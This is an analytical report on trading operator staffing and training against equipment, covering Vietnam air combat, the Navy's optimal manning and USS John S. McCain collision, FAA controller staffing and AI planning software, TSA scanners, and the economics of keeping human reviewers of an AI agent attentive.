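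His strongest evidence against the training explanation comes from 1967. Between January and July, Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost two aircraft, a better ratio than the Navy's in 1972. Top Gun didn't exist yet, and the Air Force was using the training that critics later blamed. In August, the North Vietnamese changed their tactics. Ground controllers used radar to guide a MiG-21 into position behind an American formation, where it made one supersonic pass, fired and left. In the last months before the halt, the Air Force lost 22 aircraft and shot down 20 MiGs, and every MiG victory began with an attack from behind that the crew hadn't noticed.

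Geography made this ambush much easier against the Air Force. Its aircraft mostly came overland from Thailand, so enemy radar detected them early and MiGs had room to get behind them. American radar cover on those routes was patchy or absent. The Navy mostly attacked coastal targets from the Gulf of Tonkin, covered by its own radar ships. As a result, 65 per cent of Air Force losses were aircraft already fighting defensively, compared with 20 per cent of Navy and Marine losses.

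The Navy also faced easier opposition in 1972. On 10 May its pilots shot down eight MiGs for no losses, seven of them the older MiG-17. North Vietnam then largely withdrew the MiG-17 and went back to ambushes with the MiG-21, but these ambushes rarely worked against aircraft from carriers. By Sayers's count, the Navy shot down 11 MiGs and lost three aircraft during the rest of the war.

The Air Force's results improved after August 1972, when it began using a control centre in Thailand called Teaball. The centre combined radar with intercepted enemy communications and radioed the positions of approaching MiGs to pilots. In the two months before, Air Force fighters had shot down eight MiGs and lost ten aircraft. Afterwards the Air Force shot down 26 and lost six, and its MiG-hunting patrols shot down 15 for one loss. Post-war analysis found that the crews of 81 per cent of US aircraft lost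 in air combat had been unaware of the attack or had noticed it too late to defend themselves. Sayers finds it hard to see how better training would have helped those crews.

In *The Phantom Menace*, Hankins (2013) accepts more of the popular account. He concludes that the Navy's training worked and the Air Force's earlier technical changes did not. But he also concludes that the ground radar system introduced in the last months of the 1972 campaign improved results more than Top Gun had.

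Radar explains much of the gap between the two services. It explains less of the Navy's own improvement, because the Navy already had its radar ships in the bad year. Angevine notes that the ships received a more reliable radar in early 1967, and the Navy's 9 kills for 6 losses came after that. The geography of the Gulf of Tonkin was also the same in both periods. The things that had changed for the Navy by 1972 were its training, its missiles and, on 10 May at least, the enemy's willingness to fight head-on. Air Force F-4 crews interviewed after the war gave the Navy's training as the most important reason for its higher ratio. This is only their opinion, but they belonged to a rival service and had little reason to flatter the Navy.

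The Air Force's own wartime study, Red Baron, contains evidence for investing in equipment and for investing in crews. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* records that crews who were shot down rarely saw the enemy, and that few had ever trained against small, manoeuvrable fighters. A crew can't use dogfighting skill against an attacker it doesn't know about, so warning and training were probably complements. The Navy seems to have treated them that way. It gave its ship-based controllers extensive training in fighter combat, and Top Gun taught them how and when to pass information to pilots.

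Teaball's failures also show a risk of relying on such a tool. The radio relay that carried its warnings tended to stop without notice, and at least three of the six aircraft lost after Teaball began operating went down while it wasn't working.

After the war the Air Force invested in both crews and equipment. It had set up a squadron in October 1972 to imitate MiGs in training. Research had found that most losses occurred in a pilot's first ten combat missions, so in 1975 the Air Force began Red Flag, a series of exercises meant to give pilots the experience of those missions. It later introduced radar aircraft that could warn fighters directly. Neither service tried one measure while holding the others constant, so the war doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each dollar spent on training or radar.

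### Measuring skill and equipment together

IDA, the research institute that carried out the first Red Baron analysis, has observed that US defence officials pay little explicit attention to assessment when deciding how much to spend on training. Two studies from the 1990s measured skill more directly than kill ratios can.

In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) compared how soldiers who operated the Patriot air-defence missile system performed in simulated air battles with their scores on the armed forces' entrance test of verbal and mathematical ability, allowing for differences in experience and training. A Patriot operator watches aircraft on a screen and decides which to engage, while a computer does much of the tracking, so the job is closer to overseeing AI than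 a dogfight is.

Soldiers with higher test scores generally performed better. The forces sort these scores into broad bands, and scoring one band higher was worth at least as much as an extra year of experience. The choice of operator therefore matters even when the equipment is identical. But because every operator used the same kind of equipment, the study can't show whether a better console would have narrowed or widened the gap between strong and weak operators.

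In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition defeated a large Iraqi army while losing fewer than one soldier in every 3,000. Some analysts credited technology, and others the coalition's skill or the Iraqis' lack of it. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argued that neither technology nor skill alone explained the low losses. Advanced technology could not easily explain why US Marines with much older tanks also suffered very few losses.

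To test the idea, he used computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, in which a small American force destroyed a much larger Iraqi Republican Guard force. The Iraqis had made the serious mistakes of digging their vehicles in badly and posting no forward troops to warn them of the attack. In the simulations, analysts could correct these mistakes or remove American advantages such as thermal sights, which detect heat and so work through smoke and darkness. Either change greatly increased American losses.

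Biddle concluded that technology had magnified the effect of the difference in skill. A thermal sight helps most against an enemy who has left his tank exposed, and the crew using it must be skilled enough to exploit the chance. He warned against paying for new weapons by cutting training, because that would reduce the skill that made the weapons so effective. The simulation could separate the effects of skill and technology, which no record of a real battle could do, but its results depend on its assumptions about how soldiers fight and on a single battle in open desert.

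### Smaller crews on Navy ships

In 2003 the US Navy took the opposite approach and began reducing ship crews under a policy it called "optimal manning". It did so because crews are the largest single cost over a ship's life, as GAO had just pointed out. The Navy expected new technology, more efficient working methods and more maintenance ashore to make up for the missing sailors. In the same year it replaced a classroom course of several months for new ship's officers with self-study on computer discs. The crew reductions continued until 2012, by which time the Navy had started to put some of the sailors back.

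GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) compared costs during and after this period. Personnel costs had fallen for many classes of ship, as the Navy intended. For most classes, however, higher maintenance costs cancelled out the saving, and the backlog of postponed maintenance grew. Cutting sailors can leave a crew without time for routine work such as painting, and the ship then rusts.

A 2014 Navy study cited by GAO found that the remaining sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, when the Navy's schedule allowed for about 80. To do the same work in 80 hours, a crew would have needed about a third more people. The Navy's standard working week overstated the time sailors had for productive work, as a wrong availability factor can for a review team. Its calculations also left out some of the sailors' duties.

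GAO's figures show that the promised saving hadn't appeared in the total cost of running the ships, but they don't prove that smaller crews caused all of the extra maintenance costs. Navy officials blamed both the crew cuts and longer deployments, and older ships need more repairs anyway. The Navy reduced crews across most of its surface fleet, so there was no similar group of ships with full crews for comparison.

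Ships remained short of sailors after the policy ended. GAO reported in 2021 that the surface fleet had about 15 per cent fewer enlisted sailors than it needed, a larger gap than in 2016. In 2024 it found that the Navy's carriers, surface ships and attack submarines together lacked nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors. In its survey, 63 per cent of executive officers, who are second in command of their ships, said the shortage made repairs at sea at least moderately difficult.

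### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The helmsman was handling both the steering and the engines from a touch-screen console. The captain saw that he was having difficulty and ordered the sailor at the next station to take over the engines.

While moving the engine controls to the station beside the helmsman, the crew accidentally moved the steering there too. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship on course. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman found that his controls did nothing and reported that he had lost steering, although it still worked from the other station.

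The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The screen let the crew control the destroyer's two propeller shafts together or separately. They were set to separate control at that moment, and the sailor at the engine controls slowed only the left one. The right shaft kept its earlier speed for more than a minute, which pushed the ship further to the left. By the time the crew regained control, about three minutes after the report of lost steering, it was too late to avoid the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

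In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the collision to a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from the USS Antietam, whose steering controls were quite different. The crew was also using a backup steering mode that let sailors at one station take control without the agreement of those at the other.

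The NTSB also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. With a pair of physical levers, a sailor can see or feel at once that one engine is running faster than the other. With the touch screens, the crew had to notice and interpret a display while looking for the cause of a steering failure that hadn't happened. In 2019, after crews said in surveys that they strongly preferred physical throttles, the Navy announced that it would put them back on its destroyers.

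The captain sensibly ordered a second person to help an overloaded helmsman, but the handover created the opportunity for the crew's mistake, so more people at the controls would not have solved this. Better training might have helped the sailors recognise what had happened, and a better console might have prevented the transfer or made it obvious. Investigators can't replay those three minutes with only one of these changed, so they can't say whether either would have been enough. The training and the controls were both faulty, and the Navy could afford to fix both, so it did not have to choose between them.

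## How do governments choose between hiring operators and buying equipment?

The US Navy cut its crews and expected new technology to make up for the missing sailors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, is hiring as many controllers as it can train while also replacing much of their equipment. But it still has to weigh staff against technology when it sets its staffing target, which it lowered by about 2,000 controllers in May 2026. According to The Star's *FAA cuts air traffic controller staffing target* (2026), the agency said that technology and scheduling improvements over the coming years would let it manage with fewer people.

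### What the FAA is buying

Congress approved $12.5 billion for the equipment programme in 2025. The programme includes SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), planning software that uses AI. TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA launched the $875 million project on 21 September 2026, starting with three airports around Washington. The contract runs for 12 years and also pays for a new technical backbone for the FAA's national command centre, according to Nextgov's *FAA awards software and AI contract as part of air traffic control* (2026).

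SMART combines airlines' planned flights with data on weather, winds and runway closures, and suggests changes to schedules and routes before congestion builds up. It is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across the airspace. Controllers, who keep individual aircraft apart, don't use it. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company that makes SMART, says a traffic manager always decides whether to accept a suggestion. SMART therefore assists traffic managers, and can reduce controllers' work only indirectly, by spreading out the flights that reach them.

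*The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that the FAA hired 2,028 trainees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the most since 2008. The agency lost 1,460 controllers and trainees in the same year, for a net gain of 568.

Those trainees won't relieve anyone for some time. The FAA allows two to three years for training. Congress directed the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to write *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). The report estimates that getting from a provisional job offer to full certification takes an average of at least 4.8 years at the centres that control aircraft between airports, and 5.5 years at the largest facilities that handle traffic around airports.

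Many trainees also drop out. The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people between fiscal years 2026 and 2028 and expects to lose about 2,300 trainees at its academy over the same period. By the end of 2028, it expects to have 618 more certified controllers than in 2025, or about one for every eleven people hired, though it will also have more people in training.

Keeping experienced controllers is much quicker than training new ones. In 2025 the FAA paid $12.3 million in bonuses, or about $31,000 each, to almost 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired but stayed. Many of them would probably have stayed anyway, because only 24 per cent of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility. If 24 per cent of the recipients would have left without the bonus, the FAA paid about $128,000 for each person who stayed because of it. That may still be a good price for someone who needs no training,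 but the FAA can't retain many more controllers this way, since it expects fewer than 500 people to be eligible in 2026.

### How the staffing target fell

The old target of 14,633 certified controllers came from a model that the FAA had developed with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). The FAA also had a traditional model of its own, which gave a lower number. Both start with the number of controllers needed on a busy day, one with more traffic than about nine days in ten. They then multiply it by an availability factor:

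Availability factor = (paid hours / hours available for shifts) × 7/5

The 7/5 accounts for facilities operating seven days a week while controllers work five. The result is smaller than the bank's factor of 5.5 because it covers one eight-hour shift a day, while a seat staffed around the clock needs three shifts.

| | Joint model with the union (2024) | FAA's traditional model (2024) | FAA's 2026 plan |
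|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours a year | 2,087 | 2,087 | 2,087 |
| Leave and other time not worked | 384 | 357 | – |
| Training, meetings and other duties | 336 | 128 | – |
| Hours available for shifts | 1,367 | 1,602 | about 1,560 |
| Availability factor | 2.14 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| Target for certified controllers | 14,633 | 12,242 | 12,563 |

The first two columns come from the National Academies, whose report confirms that the old target used a factor of 2.14. The 1,560 hours in the last column follow from the new factor of 1.87, assuming paid hours haven't changed.

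Dividing the old target of 14,633 by the old factor of 2.14 gives 6,838 controllers on a busy day. Multiplying 6,838 by the new factor gives a target of 12,787. The change of factor accounts for 1,846 (89 per cent) of the 2,070 controllers that the FAA removed from its target. The remaining 224 come from a slightly lower estimate of how many controllers a busy day requires.

This split is approximate because, under its traditional model, the FAA sets the number at some large facilities by a method that doesn't use the factor. A small adjustment to that model could explain the new target, although the FAA calls its method a "new controller staffing model". Increasing the factor from 1.82 to 1.87 would have raised the model's 2024 target from 12,242 to 12,578, only 15 more than the number the FAA announced.

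Most of the difference between the two older factors comes from other duties, such as training colleagues and attending safety meetings. The joint model allowed 336 hours a year for them, based partly on what regulations and the union contract require. The FAA's model started from the 200 hours that controllers had recorded and assumed that 72 of those would fit into quiet periods. The National Academies' committee thought 336 hours was probably too many. It thought 200 was probably too few, because the records were incomplete and short-staffed facilities may have skipped or rushed training. It couldn't determine the right number.

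That uncertainty greatly affects the staffing target. At the new factor, setting aside another ten hours a year for each controller, or about 12 minutes a week, would add about 80 people to the target. The whole drop in the factor from 2.14 to 1.87 corresponds to less than four hours a week for each controller.

| | Against the old target | Against the new target |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of certified controllers, September 2025 | 3,940 | 1,870 |
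| Shortage at the end of 2028, if the plan succeeds | 3,321 | 1,251 |

The new target cuts the reported shortage by more than half but adds no controllers. It has not reduced hiring either. Training capacity limits how many people the FAA can take on, so it still plans to hire 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 in the next three fiscal years, the same numbers as in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025* (2025). In the last year of the plan, the number of certified controllers rises by 178. At that pace the FAA would need another seven years to reach the new target and almost nineteen to reach the old one, though the growing number of trainees should speed this up.

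### What the union and the National Academies think

The controllers' union, NATCA, says the FAA has gone back to the staffing model that caused the shortage. When the National Academies endorsed the traditional model in June 2025, NATCA (2025) called that model "the root cause of the staffing crisis" and put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers. The union had no part in the 2026 plan (Daleo, *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says*) and disputes the new calculation.

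The National Academies' committee blamed hiring instead. Between 2013 and 2023, the FAA hired only about two thirds of the controllers required under its traditional model, partly because of budget freezes, government shutdowns and the pandemic. This is a strong reply to the union, because even a perfect model can't prevent a shortage if the agency hires too few people, but it doesn't prove that the model's hiring targets were high enough. The committee tried to check both models against evidence of safe and efficient work, but didn't have the data to settle the question.

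The committee also found that many controllers were in the wrong places. About 30 per cent of facilities were more than 10 per cent below the traditional model's staffing target, and another 30 per cent were more than 10 per cent above it. Staffing is still uneven under the new targets. In September 2025, the facility that guides aircraft into and out of New York's airports had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160, while the one in Reading had 17 against a target of 11.

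This problem isn't visible in a national total, and sending new graduates to New York is a slow way to fix it. The committee estimated that overstaffed terminal facilities had at least 1,700 full-time-equivalent controllers. Some of them could move to short-staffed facilities and requalify in about a year and a half, much faster than a new hire. But few did. On average, 218 controllers a year left facilities at least 10 per cent above their staffing targets, and only 45 of them went to facilities more than 10 per cent below theirs. A larger transfer bonus might help New York more than a bigger academy class or new software.

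### Can controllers spend more of each shift controlling traffic?

The FAA's argument for managing with fewer people rests on *time on position*, the part of a shift that a controller spends directing traffic. Its 2026 plan gives these averages for an eight-hour shift:

| Hours per shift | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On position | 4.68 | 4.01 |
| On other duties | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| Available but not assigned | 1.91 | 2.30 |

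As time on position fell, overtime rose from 1.7 per cent of controllers' hours in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2025. Overtime cost $259 million in 2025, about three and a half times the average annual cost of the SMART contract. The FAA wants to use modern scheduling software to raise time on position above five hours, and calculates that this increase would be enough to meet its staffing target.

The arithmetic is sound. About 11,000 certified controllers were working in April 2026. To match the work of 12,563 controllers who each spend the present 4.01 hours on position, they would each need to spend about 4.6 hours, slightly less than the 2008 average.

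Five hours is much more ambitious. Since 2017, the FAA's traditional model has capped the annual average at five hours by adding controllers wherever it would otherwise be higher. The National Academies' committee found that facility averages in fiscal year 2024 ranged from 2.98 to 5.08 hours. To bring the national average above five, nearly every facility would have to work as intensively as the busiest one did.

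Controllers may also be unavailable for some of the 2.3 unassigned hours. FAA officials told the committee that timekeeping records wrongly class some training and meetings as available time, because that is the default category. A facility with a morning and an evening rush also needs enough people on duty for both, and some of them will have no position to fill in between, like the bank's reviewers in a quiet spell. Better scheduling can move shifts closer to the peaks, but it can't remove all the idle time without leaving too few people for the next rush.

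The committee still found signs of waste. FAA officials regarded overtime above 2 per cent as a possible sign of understaffing, yet overtime was common even at facilities that met or exceeded their staffing targets. Poor scheduling could explain this more easily than a shortage of staff.

### The scheduling software the FAA already bought

According to the FAA's 2026 plan, the agency uses no automated tools to optimise schedules, and local managers do the work manually. The plan adds that it is "difficult to understand why no automation tools have been deployed". The National Academies' report largely explains why.

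The FAA bought a commercial scheduling package in 2010 and adapted it into OPAS (Operational Planning and Scheduling), which used traffic demand to calculate efficient start times and shifts. The FAA tried OPAS successfully at one of the centres that control aircraft between airports, and in 2016 the agency and the union agreed to introduce it. At the union's request, the FAA ran a second trial at another centre. That also succeeded, and the local union representative endorsed it.

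A joint working group and other users then asked for 264 changes. The FAA made many improvements, but the group concluded that the software needed many more. Union representatives told the committee that the software was full of bugs, didn't fit the 2016 labour contract and took managers two weeks to learn. In 2017, the FAA dropped its plans for OPAS at local facilities.

FAA headquarters kept using OPAS. When the FAA ran its published 2024 schedules through it, it found more than 4,000 violations of the rules that protect controllers from fatigue. Most facilities wrote those schedules with a program that did little to prevent such violations. As early as 2014, the National Academies had urged the FAA to make a better scheduling tool a priority.

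This history is a reason for caution about the FAA's new estimate. Software that worked in two trials never reached the other facilities, largely because it didn't fit their working practices and labour contract. When the FAA lowered its target in May 2026, it was still promising to "evaluate and implement" a replacement. The FAA's claim that its present workforce could do the job without heavy overtime depends on such software, though the new target doesn't, because nearly all of the cut comes from the availability factor.

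The FAA also has no good way yet to estimate how its other new equipment changes the number of controllers it needs. Its traditional staffing model estimates task times using studies published in 2008, 2009 and 2015. The agency expects electronic flight records and text messages between controllers and pilots to reduce workload, but the model can't include that reduction until the agency measures the tasks again.

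Critics of SMART doubt that it will do much about staffing. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told KUNR that it was "a step in the right direction" but no cure for the shortage. Don Beyer, who represents part of northern Virginia in Congress, objected to testing an unproven system on his constituents. He may overstate the danger, because controllers will still separate the aircraft, but a bad flow plan could send too many flights to one controller at once. NATCA told TPR that it had taken no part in designing or testing SMART and so couldn't judge its effect on controllers. Given the experience with OPAS, leaving the union out seems unlikely to save time.

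On the day of the launch, a blown circuit in Philadelphia and an accidentally cut backup line forced the FAA to pause flights in the north-east. The FAA's head cited the failure as proof that the old infrastructure needed replacing. The failure was a good argument for new cables and circuits, which are also part of the modernisation programme, but better planning software would not have prevented it.

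### Baggage scanners and the screeners they would replace

The US government made a more explicit comparison between people and equipment in 2005. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had until the end of 2003 to screen all checked baggage for explosives. It bought X-ray scanners, as well as machines that detect traces of explosives but need more work from screeners. At first the TSA usually put the scanners in airport lobbies as stand-alone machines, which needed more screeners and handled fewer bags an hour than scanners built into the airport's conveyor belts.

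The TSA estimated that these built-in, or *in-line*, systems would save the federal government about $1.3 billion over seven years at nine airports where it had agreed to help pay for them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005). The agency expected to recover its initial investment in a little over a year.

If the $1.3 billion is net of the cost of the systems, and the savings came evenly over time, a payback of 1.1 years implies an investment of about $240 million and savings of about $220 million a year. Most of those savings would have come from employing fewer screeners. AviationPros' *Efficient Airport Screening Could Bring Big Savings* describes an attempt to extend the estimate to the whole country. The national estimate was based on assumed staff cuts of at least 59 per cent at the airports that changed systems, which came to 14,394 fewer screeners. At an assumed $50,000 each,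 that would save about $720 million a year.

In testimony the following year, GAO reported that, according to the TSA, many of the first in-line systems had not achieved the anticipated savings. Buying them could still have been worthwhile. On the figures above, if the systems had saved only half as much as expected, they would have paid for themselves in a little over two years and saved more than $500 million over seven. They would have broken even with about a sixth of the expected savings.

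The TSA's estimate covered airports that the agency had already chosen to fund, which may have been unusually good candidates. It also counted only federal costs and savings, so the payback for everyone involved would have been longer if airports paid the rest of the installation costs. But because the TSA had estimated the saving, it could later see that the systems had fallen short. The FAA has published no similar estimate of how many controllers' work its new equipment will save, so nobody will be able to check whether the equipment saves as much as expected.

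### What tips the decision

Budget rules can matter as much as the merits of each option. Controllers' salaries need new funding every year, so a budget dispute can stop hiring at short notice. After automatic spending cuts froze recruitment in 2013, the FAA hired 1,362 fewer controllers than planned over three years. A lapse in funding at the start of fiscal year 2026 led some candidates to turn down jobs and some trainees to leave, even though the academy stayed open. Congress also has to fund equipment, but a large grant can pay for several years of work, and a short purchasing delay doesn't usually make trained people leave.

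A shortage of controllers takes longer to correct than a surplus because of training time. About 9 per cent of controllers retire or leave each year, so the FAA could eliminate a 5 per cent surplus in about seven months by pausing recruitment, whereas training enough people to fill a 5 per cent shortage could take three to five years. As long as the benefit of new equipment is uncertain, this is a reason to set the staffing target too high rather than too low.

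Politicians also get more credit for some purchases than for others. The transportation secretary presented SMART to the public. The FAA (2026) announced its workforce plan as a "bold, new" hiring plan without mentioning that the target had fallen. Hiring figures are good for announcements because they are available immediately, while the number of certified controllers changes slowly. A program for writing shift schedules attracts little attention, even though the FAA expects better scheduling to close its entire staffing gap.

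If the staffing target is wrong, most of the consequences fall on people who didn't set it. A target that is too high makes taxpayers pay for idle controllers, while one that is too low leaves controllers working six-day weeks, trainees waiting longer for instruction and passengers waiting for flights. The National Academies found that 19 large, understaffed facilities handled 27 per cent of commercial traffic and accounted for 40 per cent of delays. Staffing caused only some of those delays, but a national average would still hide them.

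The FAA could have kept the higher target, even if the union's model overstated the need. It could then have lowered the target at each facility once new software had raised time on position and reduced overtime there. Waiting to lower the target would have added almost nothing to salary costs, because the agency is already hiring as many people as it can train.

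## Why does attentive review cost more as a system improves?

The bank's staffing calculations treated a reviewer's catch rate as fixed, but that rate also depends on how often the system makes mistakes. A reviewer who finds an error in one case out of ten has a reason to look closely and gets regular practice. If the bank improves its agent until only one case in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer loses both, and the bank has to spend more to get the same care.

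### Rare errors are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), they reported how the miss rate changed with *prevalence*, the share of images that contained a tool:

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
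| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up the search sooner. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Suppose the bank's reviewers behaved in the same way. If 10 per cent of 10,000 cases are wrong, they catch 840 of the 1,000 errors and miss 160. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, they catch 70 of the 100 errors and miss 30. Fewer errors get through, so customers still benefit from the better agent. But the reviewers now read 143 cases for each error they catch, up from 12. Most of that twelvefold rise comes from there being fewer errors to find. If reviewers had still missed only 16 per cent of errors, the rise would have been tenfold, so lapses of attention add about a fifth to the number of cases read per error caught.

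Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the finger, because people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times pressed it again before they could stop themselves. The effect mostly disappeared when people could correct their last answer. An undo button would cost the bank little, but later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people still often missed rare targets in baggage-like images even when they could correct themselves.

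Experts show the effect in real work too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms showing cancer to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, missed 12 per cent.

Those radiologists worked without a machine's opinion, and when a system offers one, automation bias can add to the problem. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent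 it. A related lapse, in which people stop monitoring a system closely, appeared mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. The bank might be tempted to give its reviewers other work during quiet spells, which would create that competition.

### Skills fade when the system does the work

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they still expect people to take over when the automation can't cope. Operators therefore face the hardest moments with little recent practice. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, which their successors would never do. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment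 in training, because their operators rarely had to step in.

The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already done more than 2,000 examinations.

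The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill. It was observational, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed at the same time. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. In the AI-assisted examinations they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the rate before AI arrived and suggests that something else had changed.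 Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. If AI was responsible, the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit that a hospital could probably reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests taking the AI away from time to time to keep people's skills sharp. The bank could have each reviewer process some requests by hand every week. This would use up hours the agent was meant to save, so those hours should be counted in the agent's cost.

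### How much would the bank have to pay for care?

Reviewers could also read less carefully because careful reading isn't worth the effort to them. Suppose a careful check takes an amount c of the reviewer's time and effort. The system errs with probability p, and a careful reviewer catches a share q of its errors. The bank can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for each case that turns out to be right.

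Chance that the case is right without a check = 1 − p

Chance that it is right after a careful check = 1 − p + pq

The check raises the reviewer's chance of getting the bonus by pq, so it pays only if the bonus multiplied by pq is at least c:

Smallest bonus = c / (pq)

If c is $1 and a careful reviewer catches every error (q = 1), the bonus must be $10 when the system errs in 10 per cent of cases and $1,000 when it errs in 0.1 per cent. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School published this result in 2025 and call it the *human–AI contracting paradox*.

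The bank pays the bonus on nearly every case because the system gets nearly every case right, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would collect the bonus 999 times in 1,000.

| | Errors in 10% of cases | Errors in 1% | Errors in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus per correct case | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Loss per error that justifies $1 of effort | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
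| Loss per error that justifies paying the bonus | $100 | $10,000 | $1 million |

When errors are that rare, a check is worth its dollar of effort if a mistake would cost the bank more than $1,000. But the bank gains from paying for the check only if a mistake would cost more than $1 million. Between those figures, the bank would do better to skip the check, even though the check is worth the effort. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says firms in this position may delay the better AI, rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

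Economists call the difference between the $1,000 bonus and the $1 of effort a *rent*, meaning pay beyond what would compensate the worker for the effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds the same mechanism in a model of investment firms. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent.

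### Are there cheaper ways to pay?

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a theorem that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The theorem assumes that workers know the error rate, care only about pay and effort, and value a risky payment at its average. It also assumes that the employer can't observe effort or take money from workers, and that pay rises linearly with accuracy. Real reviewers also care about customers and their own reputation, so the bonus needed may be much smaller than the formula implies. Several of the other assumptions can also fail, and the bank could use that to pay less.

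The simplest alternative is to pay for each error caught. With errors in 0.1 per cent of cases, this bounty would also have to be $1,000, because a reviewer finds only one error in every 1,000 checks. But the bank would pay it only once in 1,000 checks, so the average cost would be $1 a case, the same as the cost of the reviewer's effort. In this calculation, attentive review doesn't cost more as the system improves.

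Yin and colleagues' theorems don't cover bounties, because they apply to payment rules that depend only on whether the final output is right. Under those rules, an error that the reviewer corrected counts the same as an output that was right from the start. This is realistic for someone who uses an AI tool and hands in a finished report, but less so for the bank, which can record both the agent's proposal and the reviewer's decision.

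Bounties still have practical drawbacks. A reviewer who reads 100 cases a day would earn one every ten working days on average, and would earn none in about one month out of seven. The bank would have to confirm every claimed error, or reviewers could reject good payments to collect bounties. A reviewer who noticed a recurring fault would also lose income by reporting its cause.

The bank could instead punish misses. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would make checking worthwhile, and a perfect reviewer would never pay it. But few employees would accept such a contract, and the law may forbid it. Dismissal is legal and costs most people far more than $1,000. But a careful reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors would still miss about two real ones in a year of 20,000 cases, so if the bank dismissed people after one miss, it would lose good reviewers after about six months on average.

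The bank could also reward a long clean record. Suppose it pays $1,600 only if all of a reviewer's last 1,000 decisions were correct. Someone who approves everything unread has a 37 per cent chance of earning the reward, so careful work raises the expected payment by about $1,010, just enough to cover $1,000 of effort. That comes to $1.60 a case instead of $1,000. But the bank would need to find out whether every decision was correct, and a reviewer who discovered an early mistake would have no reason to keep trying.

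The saving also disappears if the agent keeps improving and the batch stays the same size. With one error in a million cases, the careless reviewer would almost always win, and the cost would return to about $1,000 a case. Yin and colleagues prove that any rule based only on correctness has this weakness as the error rate p approaches zero. For complicated rules, they show only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

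### Is less checking always worse?

Reviewers who check less as the AI improves may be making good use of their time. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI lets them spend less effort on each project and complete more projects, so total performance rises. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI leads to worse results. If they underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly. This suggests that the bank should show reviewers the agent's measured error rate for each type of request, which would cost little.

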